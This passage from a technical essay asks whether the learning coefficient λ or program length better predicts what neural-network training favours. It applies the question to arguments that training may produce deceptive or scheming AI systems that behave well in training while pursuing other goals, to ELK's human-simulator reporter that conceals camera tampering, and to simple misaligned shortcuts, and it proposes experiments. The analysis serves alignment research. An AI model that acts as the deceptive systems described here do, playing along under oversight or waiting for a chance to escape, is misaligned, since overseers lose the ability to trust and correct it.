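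| 5 | Training favours simpler systems | Holds for the posterior, and is an empirical question for gradient descent |

Premise 3 survives because the λ of a region is the smallest coefficient among its best weights.

Premise 2 fails because λ depends on how a network uses its parts in training. A deceptive system behaves well because it works out what its trainers will reward, so errors in its representation of the training process raise its loss. An honest system, meaning one with the intended goal, could contain the same representation without relying on it. If 20 weights encode the representation, they could add as much as 10 to the deceptive system's λ and nothing to the honest one's. Carlsmith's related objection about parameter counts is that reasoning about when to play along may take extra parameters.

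On premise 4, a short goal makes a deceptive system simpler as measured by program length, but not as measured by λ. Hubinger says that a deceptive system performs equally well in training whether it cares about gold coins, stamps or paperclips. If so, small changes to the weights that encode its goal don't affect the loss, and these weights add nothing to λ. Whether this gives the deceptive system an advantage over an honest one depends on how precisely training fixes the honest system's goal. If small changes to the honest system's goal weights change its behaviour, each weight can add up to 1/2 to λ. If the honest system selects its goal by a comparison that small changes don't affect, its goal weights also add nothing, and the deceptive system loses this advantage.

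### Carlsmith's doubts about the size of the difference

*Scheming AIs* distinguishes two measures of the simplicity of a network's algorithm. One is the algorithm's length when written as code, and the other is the number of parameters the network uses to encode it. Carlsmith prefers the second because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

By that measure, Carlsmith expects deceptive goals to have only a small advantage. Any capable system must represent concepts such as honesty and reward, whatever its goal. A simpler goal therefore saves only the difference in length between a pointer to one concept and a pointer to another. If the world model contains 2^50 concepts, an efficient code needs about 50 bits on average to point to one. At one parameter per bit, the deceptive system saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

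Whether a saving of 50 parameters is small depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith is most convinced by the argument that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses that increase reward. In that case, the saving matters only as a share of the whole model, and this share is negligible. In a Bayesian posterior, however, the absolute number matters. If the honest goal fixes 50 more weights and each adds 1/2 to λ, its λ is higher by 25. After a million samples, the posterior odds in favour of deception would be about e^345 to one if nothing else differed. But the deceptive system's extra reasoning would cancel this advantage if it raised the average loss by 0.00035.

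Hubinger describes preventing deception as overcoming a number of bits by which training favours it, and says that 10 bits might be manageable while 10,000 would be much worse. This number stays the same however long training lasts if we measure simplicity by program length, but it grows with the amount of data if we use λ. For example, a deceptive solution whose λ is 10 lower than that of a non-deceptive one would gain about 100 bits of advantage as the data grew from a thousand samples to a million.

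The two measures also predict different deceptive goals. Carlsmith points out that if training strongly favours simple goals, it should produce the simplest possible long-term goal, which might be to maximise hydrogen even if the training was about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this prediction, and λ doesn't support it either, because all goals that motivate the same training behaviour add the same amount to λ.

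But if the loss is flat in these directions, it does not keep the goal in place. *Scheming AIs* credits Katja Grace with the objection that a deceptive system's goal might drift from one long-term goal to another during training. A system that expected this drift would have less reason to protect its current goal by behaving well.

Hubinger's evidence for premise 5 fits λ better than it fits program length. Mingard and colleagues compared how often gradient descent finds a particular function with how often random weights that fit the data compute it, and found similar probabilities. This supports a preference for functions that occupy a lot of weight space, but connecting that preference to short programs requires a separate argument. Carlsmith cites experiments in which random weights were more likely to compute functions whose outputs compress well.

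Carlsmith also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability, since "training favours simple solutions" would then be uninformative. A similar problem arises with λ, because Watanabe's theorem already guarantees that the posterior favours a low λ among equally good solutions. The argument therefore needs evidence that deceptive solutions have a low λ and that training resembles the posterior. Hubinger's talk provides some evidence for the resemblance but none about the λ of deceptive solutions.

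The talk has a separate argument for the case where the result depends on the path training takes. In this argument, giving a system's existing goals a longer time horizon is a small change that greatly improves performance. Replacing program length with λ doesn't affect this argument.

### Counting goals, functions and weights

Carlsmith also sets out a counting argument:

1. An honest system needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training.
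2. A deceptive system can do well with almost any long-term goal, provided that playing along is a good strategy.
3. So there are more deceptive systems than honest ones that do well in training.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a deceptive system.

Carlsmith doesn't accept the step from 3 to 4 as it stands. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the numbers are weak evidence of where Bob ate. Similarly, if there were 2^100 deceptive goals for every honest one, 100 training steps that each halved the remaining possibilities could overcome the difference. Carlsmith relies instead on a looser argument that deception should be taken seriously because it could arise in many ways. He puts the probability of such scheming at about 25 per cent for a capable, goal-directed system trained by standard methods.

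Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions because the same reasoning would prove that networks can't generalise. In their example, a network learns four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples get most other sums wrong. Yet networks trained on this task do generalise. Networks can also learn solutions that don't generalise. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data.

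This is a strong objection to counting functions, but counting weight settings can give the opposite answer. As an invented example, suppose a network has 1,000 bits of weights.

| Solution | Bits it fixes | Weight settings | Distinct functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule for addition | 200 | 2^800 | 1 |
| Memorised examples, with anything elsewhere | 600 | 2^400 | Up to 2^400 |

Steven Byrnes replies in the comments on the essay that memorisation accounts for up to 2^400 times as many functions, but the general rule accounts for 2^400 times as many weight settings. A simple specification leaves more bits free to take any value, so he regards the counting and simplicity arguments as equivalent, and thinks neither predicts that networks will fail to generalise.

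Counting weight settings doesn't by itself favour deception or honesty. Suppose that 50 bits encode a system's goal, that honesty requires one setting of them, and that half of all settings would motivate deception. Deception then allows 2^49 times as many goals as honesty. If planning the deception fixes 30 additional bits, deceptive systems still have 2^19 times as many weight settings as honest ones. If it fixes 60 additional bits instead, honest systems have 2^11 times as many as deceptive ones. The number of possible goals is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which kind of system has more weight settings.

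Premises 1 and 2 therefore still hold, premise 3 becomes a question about volumes, and the inference to 4 fails unless training resembles sampling by volume. λ describes how these volumes change as data accumulate. After a million samples, a difference of 5 in λ changes the ratio between two volumes by a factor of about 2^100, which would either cancel Carlsmith's imagined ratio of 2^100 or square it, depending on which goals have the lower λ.

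Volume also depends on what one measures it in. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate this. In the paradox, the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how one picks the chord. The last column of the table, which isn't part of the usual paradox, gives the chance that the chord passes within a small distance δ of the centre of a circle with radius 1.

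| Method of picking the chord | Chance that it is longer than the side | Chance that it passes within δ of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Two random endpoints | 1/3 | about 0.64δ |
| Random point on a random radius | 1/2 | δ |
| Random midpoint in the disc | 1/4 | δ² |

λ corresponds to the exponent of δ, which is the same for the first two methods although their probabilities differ. Using λ therefore removes some of the arbitrariness, but the third method shows that some remains. For a neural network, the distribution of the initial weights provides a natural choice of measure. Even so, the post argues that selection can make rare features common. Very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

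Belrose and Pope also deny that networks will have a separate slot for a goal. They think a network learns many context-dependent habits, and that people then describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. This counts against Hubinger's division of a system into three parts and the 50-bit example above, but not against λ, which requires only a region of weight space defined by behaviour.

Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. One of their reasons is that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. λ does not support this reason if such chances never occur in training.

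### Reporting what a human would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some plans would involve tampering with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen when it isn't. The model may represent the tampering internally, and its designers want it to report the tampering to them.

Suppose they train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" using the predictor's internal state. The training answers come from people looking at situations they can understand. There are two reporters that could learn to give these answers:

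- The direct translator works out what the predictor's internal state represents and reports it in human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

When a thief has fooled the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

| | Premise | With λ in place of program length |
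|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both reporters fit the training answers equally well | Survives only if the human answers contain no mistakes |
| 2 | The human simulator can be simpler | Becomes an empirical question |
| 3 | Training favours the simpler reporter | Holds for the posterior, and is an empirical question for gradient descent |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. One reason to expect such cases is that a powerful predictor may represent the world very differently from people, so a complete translation would be long. But the learning coefficient λ doesn't count what the translator needs only for situations people can't understand.

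For example, suppose the predictor's weights are fixed and each of the reporter's weights takes ten bits to state. The human simulator uses 20 weights, all of which matter in training. The direct translator uses ten weights that matter in training and 20 that matter only in harder cases. Each weight that matters in training adds 1/2 to λ, and each of the others adds a constant ten bits.

| Reporter | λ | Cost after a million samples | Cost after a trillion samples |
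|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 10 | 199 bits | 399 bits |
| Direct translator | 5 | 300 bits | 399 bits |
| Correct in training, arbitrary elsewhere | 5 | 100 bits | 199 bits |

The human simulator has a shorter program than the direct translator (200 bits versus 300), but the direct translator has a lower learning coefficient λ. After a million samples the simulator still has the lower total penalty, and the two totals are about equal only after a trillion. A reporter that translates correctly in training and gives arbitrary answers elsewhere has the lowest total throughout. Such reporters may be much less common in real networks, which use the same weights for easy and hard cases. To find out, someone would have to train reporters on questions whose answers people can check later.

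Human mistakes could matter more than either measure. Suppose one training answer in 10,000 is wrong in a way that the simulator predicts, and each of these errors adds five natural-logarithm units to the translator's loss. Over a million samples, the errors add 500 units, while an advantage of 5 in λ amounts to only 69.

The prize results also discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator ignores much of what the predictor represents. The objection is that a reporter could also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose a situation consistent with the video. Replacing program length with λ might make this problem worse. If many ways of scrambling the state work equally well, the weights that do the scrambling can vary freely and add little to λ.

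### A shortcut that fits slightly worse

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state their argument in terms of λ from the start. Their example of a simple misaligned solution and a complex aligned one, described earlier, is part of a broader case about alignment training:

1. Most current alignment methods, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or on human preferences, work by changing the training data. They affect what happens inside a model only indirectly.
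2. The behaviour that designers want involves many rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions, and a simpler strategy can satisfy most of them.
3. The simpler strategy has a lower λ.
4. With limited data, the posterior can favour a lower λ despite a higher loss.
5. Gradient descent is similar enough to the posterior for this to happen in practice.

They conclude that designers need to understand how data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure determines behaviour in new situations. They add that compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot could make the problem worse, because compression trades some accuracy for lower complexity.

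Premise 4 follows from the free energy formula when its conditions hold. For premise 5, they cite Carroll and colleagues' experiments on linear rules, which matched the prediction for short lists of rules but not for long ones. Premise 3 has the least support. They equate simplicity with using fewer effective parameters, which is a reasonable guess about λ, but they don't estimate λ for any aligned or misaligned model. Carlsmith's point about pointers also applies here, because a model that already understands human values might need few extra weights to follow them.

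This shortcut makes mistakes in training, so training data can be evidence against it. Suppose it fails in one training case out of 100,000 and loses five units each time, and that its λ is lower by 100. The posterior would favour it until about 35 million samples. If the designers made such cases a hundred times more common and the coefficients stayed the same, the posterior would stop favouring it at about 250,000 samples. More data of this kind would not be evidence against Hubinger's deceptive system, which makes no mistakes in training.

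Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that trial and error has worked so far and may keep working. They reply that engineers also built early steam engines without much theory, but needed thermodynamics once they pushed engines to extreme pressures and temperatures. The second is that networks may be too complicated to understand. They reply that interpretability researchers have already found meaningful structure in large language models, and that astronomers once thought the insides of stars were beyond study. These replies support looking for a theory of generalisation, but they don't show that λ is the right quantity to build it on.

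### When program length is a good enough guide

There is a reasonable case for continuing to use program length. Nobody can estimate λ for a system that doesn't exist yet, but people can roughly compare the lengths of two descriptions. For a fixed amount of data, λ log n is itself a description length, and log n grows slowly, increasing by a factor of only 1.5 between a million samples and a billion. In the noisy program codes that Clift and colleagues studied, a short program also guarantees a low λ. And program length, unlike λ, depends on behaviour outside the training data.

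Carlsmith observes that different measures of complexity often agree, without assuming that they all reflect one objective property. Belrose, however, would be shocked if the simplicity bias of neural networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

The approximation is most reliable when the difference in length is large. In the addition example, memorising the 992 answers takes about 14,000 bits, while a program that adds two numbers might take a few hundred. Switching to a different programming language would be unlikely to reverse that ranking, and program length correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

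The difference in complexity between two goals may be far smaller. If the systems with those goals share a world model, Carlsmith estimates the difference at about 50 bits at most. The choice of programming language could easily change it by more than that.

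## Experiments that could tell the two measures apart

For goals this close in complexity, only an experiment can show which measure training follows. The experiment needs two solutions that fit the training data equally well, and the one with the longer program must have the lower λ. If the losses differed, researchers could explain the result under either measure as a trade-off between fit and simplicity. If the same solution were simpler by both measures, the result would support both. The solutions must also behave differently on some inputs outside the training data, so that researchers can tell which one a network has learned.

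### Measuring program length separately from λ

The size of a compressed network is a poor substitute for program length here. Urdshals and colleagues found that it rises with the estimated λ in the Pythia models, so a test that used it would compare λ with something close to itself.

Marty and colleagues estimated description length another way, which has the same problem. They added up the extra loss a network incurs on new examples before it has fully learned a feature. For a Bayesian learner, this total is about λ log n.

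Across all their settings, the dataset sizes where features switched had a correlation of 0.976 with those their theory predicted. But the competing features differed in loss, so replacing the theory's fixed description length with λ log n would hardly change the predictions. Suppose a switch comes at 10,000 examples. Making the gap in loss 100 times smaller would move the switch to 1 million examples if the description length is fixed, and to about 1.5 million if it grows like log n.

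For a small task, researchers could do better by listing every program up to some length in several simple languages and keeping only pairs of solutions that rank in the same order in every language. They would have to choose the languages before training any networks.

### The bracket experiment

The closest existing experiment is the bracket experiment in *Patterning*. Its task comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Under the counting rule, a string is correct if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfies both rules or neither. The test strings, such as "))((", satisfy only the counting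 rule, so a network that follows the nesting rule exactly scores 1 on them and one that follows the counting rule scores 0.

The researchers behind *Patterning* wanted to change which rule networks learn by changing λ. They took 30 of the trained networks and estimated, for each of 1,024 training strings, how much giving that string more weight would raise each network's coefficient. They then compared the three networks that scored highest on the test strings with the three that scored lowest. Two kinds of string stood out:

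- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. They raised the coefficient more for networks that check nesting.
- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets are ahead for at least as much of the string as opening ones. They were meant to raise the coefficient of networks that count.

The researchers made two new training sets by replacing some of the ordinary incorrect strings with many copies of one kind of string in the first set and the other kind in the second. Both rules still classified every training string correctly. The researchers re-estimated the coefficients of 15 existing networks on each set, then trained 100 new networks per set, using ten initialisations and ten orderings of the data.

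| Training set | Change in estimated coefficients | Mean test score of 100 new networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Much higher for nesting, about the same for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Lower for both, and most of all for nesting | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. The almost-equal strings were meant to make counting more complex, but they made nesting simpler instead. The gap in complexity still moved in favour of nesting, and the networks shifted towards nesting too.

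At first sight, this refutes program length as the measure of simplicity. The lengths of the two rules' programs don't depend on which strings are in the training set, so a prior based on those lengths should give the same odds each time.

The refutation fails because the networks don't follow the rules exactly. Even the three best nesting networks got about 9 per cent of the test strings wrong, and nobody knows the length of a program that computes what they do. The losses may not have been equal either, since a network can classify a string correctly without being certain. The first new training set contains 36,600 copies of almost-nested strings. If the loss on each copy were 0.01 higher for nesting networks than for counting networks, their total loss would be 366 units higher, or about 528 bits. That is probably far more than the difference in length between the two programs, so a prior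 based on program length would also predict a move towards counting.

The experiment also may not have changed λ. Almost-nested strings make up about 0.5 per cent of randomly generated strings, so the original set already contained some. Making them more common changes the constant c in the volume law, but not the exact λ of a solution that fits every training string perfectly. The share of almost-nested strings rose from about 0.25 per cent to about 18 per cent, a factor of about 73. If only those strings constrain a particular weight, its acceptable range becomes about 8.5 times narrower, so the weight takes about three more bits to specify, however much data there is. A few dozen such weights could account for the whole result. On this reading, the experiment shows that the volume around a solution matters, but doesn't show that the exponent λ matters.

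The researchers also didn't sample the posterior or include a control set of equally difficult strings that affect both rules alike. The added strings could therefore have changed the path gradient descent took for reasons unrelated to the posterior.

### How the odds should change with more data

A sharper test would vary the number of samples n. Suppose solutions A and B fit equally well, A has the shorter program, and B's learning coefficient λ is lower by 0.5. Under singular learning theory, the posterior odds in favour of B then grow like n^0.5, so they increase tenfold between 10,000 and 1,000,000 samples. If the odds depend only on program length, they stay the same as the number of samples grows.

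The odds at any single n also depend on unknown constants, so both predictions have to start from a measured value. Suppose B wins 20 per cent of the time at 10,000 samples.

| Samples n | Odds for B if λ decides | Share of B if λ decides | Share of B if program length decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 20% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 0.79 | 44% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 71% | 20% |

With 100 runs at each size, an expected share of 20 per cent would rarely come out above 30 per cent by chance, so the two predictions would be easy to tell apart. A difference of 1 in multiplicity would change the factor of ten to 15 or 6.7.

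This works only if the difference in λ is small. If it were 5, the odds would change by a factor of ten billion, and researchers would probably see the same one, A or B, at every size.

Each measure could also predict a different part of the result. If researchers plot the log odds against log n for many pairs of solutions, λ predicts the slopes of the lines, and program length may still predict their heights.

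### A short program against an error-correcting one

An experiment could separate the two measures by comparing a short, fragile program with a longer one that corrects its own errors. The noisy program codes that Murfet and Troiani study suit this comparison because error correction can lower λ in them.

Suppose the short program has four entries that must all be right, so its λ is 2. The longer program tolerates an error in any one of those four, which lowers their contribution to 1, and adds one unprotected entry that contributes 1/2, so its λ is 1.5. If the longer program is also ten bits longer and the other constants are equal, the odds in its favour are √n/1,024, where n is the number of samples. It would have about 9 per cent of the posterior at 10,000 samples and 49 per cent at a million. A prior based on program length alone would give it about 0.1 per cent at any sample size.

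Researchers would list all the programs that solve the task, as Snikkers and colleagues did for five-state automata, and calculate λ for each. They would then sample codes from the posterior at several values of n and count how many are close to each program.

The two programs should have the same number of entries that never matter, because otherwise a lower λ might come from those entries instead of from error correction. The known bound covers only a restricted model in which no other entry can go wrong, so the researchers would have to sample from that model. The error-correcting program probably takes longer to run, so if it lost, a preference for speed could be the reason.

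The design doesn't carry over easily to ordinary networks, where repeating a calculation can't correct a wrong weight. Researchers could add fresh noise to the weights at every step, but then the fragile solution would make more mistakes during training, so the losses would no longer be equal.

### One task in two architectures

Program length in a fixed language doesn't depend on the network's architecture, but λ does. Researchers could therefore look for two solutions whose order by λ reverses between two architectures. If λ determines which solution training selects, training should select a different one in each architecture.

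The two small polynomial models from the discussion of Skalse's criticism have this property. In the model ax⁴ + b³, the function x⁴ has the lower λ, and its odds against the constant 1 grow by a factor of 4.6 between 10,000 and 1,000,000 samples, while in a³x⁴ + b they shrink by the same factor. The constant has the shorter program in any ordinary programming language. These models are a good place to start because every λ is known exactly.

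For real networks, the bracket task is promising. Li and colleagues trained 90 transformers of each depth, and the depth strongly affected which rule they learned:

| Layers | Networks that followed the counting rule perfectly | Networks that scored at least 0.9 for nesting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 |

LSTMs, an older recurrent design, leaned towards nesting in every run. Li and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule depends on such settings, but they didn't estimate λ. To complete the test, someone would have to show that the order of the rules' λ values reverses when the preference does.

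One-layer transformers may be unable to check nesting, so the comparison should use networks that can demonstrably follow both rules. Weight decay is another confound, because it pushed two-layer networks towards nesting but one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting. Changing the random initialisation or the order of the data could also move the test score by more than 0.9.

Average scores can also mislead. Eighteen of the one-layer networks judged the test strings only by their first bracket, which gives a score of about 0.55. A mean near 0.5 could therefore come from a mixture of the two rules or from a third rule, so researchers need to classify each network separately.

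Other work gives reasons to expect large differences between architectures. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2025 study that designed networks with special activation functions to favour complex functions over simple ones. It also cites a 2026 comparison of transformers and LSTMs on rules that depend on only a few input bits, including parity. Transformers were so biased towards simple functions that the researchers could construct noisy datasets from which transformers failed to learn. A parity rule over a few bits has a short program, since the program only has to list the bits. This suggests that a function with a short program may not be simple for a transformer, although parity is also hard for gradient descent to find.

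Someone who favours program length could reply that each architecture has its own natural programming language. Their view would then survive this test, but program length would depend on the network, much as λ does.

### The mouse in a shifted room

The third design applies the test to goals. Researchers would keep the cheese in the corner, so that both goals earn full reward, and change the mazes in a way that raises λ for one goal only. *Patterning* similarly proposes reweighting the mazes that affect the two goals differently. But if reweighting changes only the constant c, the result would be as ambiguous as the one for brackets, so adding a new kind of maze would be better.

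The new mazes should make corner-seeking more complex. In the game that Elliott and colleagues used, networks already learn to seek the corner when the cheese is always there, so making that goal simpler would have no visible effect.

For example, the researchers could place the same room at different positions in a larger image, with the cheese still in the room's top-left corner. A network could then no longer find the corner from fixed coordinates and would have to detect the walls, which may take more precisely set weights. A cheese-seeker that compares the positions of the mouse and the cheese could work as before. The descriptions "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" would stay the same, and so would the program "move up unless there is a wall directly above, otherwise move left", which reaches the corner in every room.

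If λ determines which behavior training selects, and shifting the room raises corner-seeking's λ above that of cheese-seeking, cheese-seeking should become more common as the number of episodes grows. The shift should make no difference if program length determines the selection instead.

The prediction for program length holds only if the program that detects walls was already the shortest one for corner-seeking. If a program with fixed coordinates was shorter, the shifted rooms would rule it out, and program length would also predict more cheese-seeking. The shifted corner may also be harder for gradient descent to find.

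Settings that seem unrelated to the goals can also matter. Elliott and colleagues varied the discount factor, which determines how much less a later reward is worth. When the cheese could be anywhere in 60 or 70 per cent of episodes, some of their networks went through the stage of heading for the corner via the cheese with a discount factor of 0.98, but none did with 0.99. The experiment should therefore keep the discount factor fixed.

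| Design | If λ decides | If program length decides | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile program against error-correcting one | The correcting program gains as n grows | The fragile program keeps a constant advantage | Entries that never matter, running time |
| Two architectures | The favourite reverses | The favourite stays the same | Weight decay, initialisation, a rule that one architecture can't express |
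| Mouse in a shifted room | Cheese-seeking gains as n grows | No change | A shorter program that the new mazes rule out, ease of discovery |

### Finding out what went wrong

If networks don't behave as λ predicts, there are at least three possible explanations: λ may be the wrong measure, gradient descent may not follow the posterior, or the estimates of λ may be inaccurate. To separate the first two, researchers can compare trained networks with weights sampled from the posterior on the same data.

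| Posterior samples | Trained networks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow λ | Follow λ | λ is useful for predicting training, at least on this task |
| Follow λ | Don't follow λ | Gradient descent doesn't follow the posterior |
| Don't follow λ | Don't follow λ | λ is inaccurate, n is too small, or the theorem's conditions don't hold |
| Don't follow λ | Follow λ | Something else that goes with λ, such as ease of discovery, affects training |

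If the conditions of Watanabe's theorem hold, the posterior must eventually follow λ, so the first column is mainly a check on the experiment. The second column tests whether λ predicts what training produces.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind for image classifiers whose weights are each +1 or −1. It estimates how many settings of the weights give each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and favours combinations it has rarely visited. Each visit raises the estimated count for that combination. Once the walk visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true proportions.

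Pakman and colleagues used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Networks trained by gradient descent generally did better on new images than typical parameter settings that classified every training image correctly, but the advantage tended to shrink as the training set grew. They think this explains why earlier studies disagreed, since those that found a large advantage for gradient descent had used at most 32 training examples. A mismatch found when testing λ on a small dataset may therefore disappear on a larger one.

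The same method could count how many settings of a binary network follow each bracket rule. But λ isn't defined for such a network, because it has only finitely many settings. Once the data have ruled out every setting that makes mistakes, the odds between the two rules stop changing, as program length predicts. A test of λ therefore needs weights that can vary almost continuously. Running the same task with both kinds of weights would be informative, since the odds should keep changing with nearly continuous weights and level off with binary ones.

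Errors in the estimates are a serious problem, because these designs depend on differences in λ of about 0.5. Lakkapragada estimated λ for networks that multiply their input by two low-rank matrices, where the theory gives an exact formula. The curve fitted to the estimates had the right overall shape, but its main terms were about 13 per cent too low. When λ is in the thousands, that is an error of several hundred.

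Lakkapragada's estimates for polynomials were also below the expected values. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes different coefficients give the same function, but polynomials with different coefficients can't agree on a whole interval. A more likely reason is that high powers have almost no effect on a short interval around zero. If x is between −0.5 and 0.5, then x²⁰ is never more than about one millionth, so changing its coefficient has little effect on the sampler. The largest polynomials also had more coefficients than the 500 data points could determine.

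Researchers can avoid some of these errors by using models where λ is known exactly. They can sample the posterior at several values of n and check that the odds change at the predicted rate. If the odds do, the sampler works well enough, and the researchers can train networks of the same kind by gradient descent. For larger networks, they can estimate the difference in λ from the rate at which the sampled odds change, which avoids subtracting one large, uncertain number from another.
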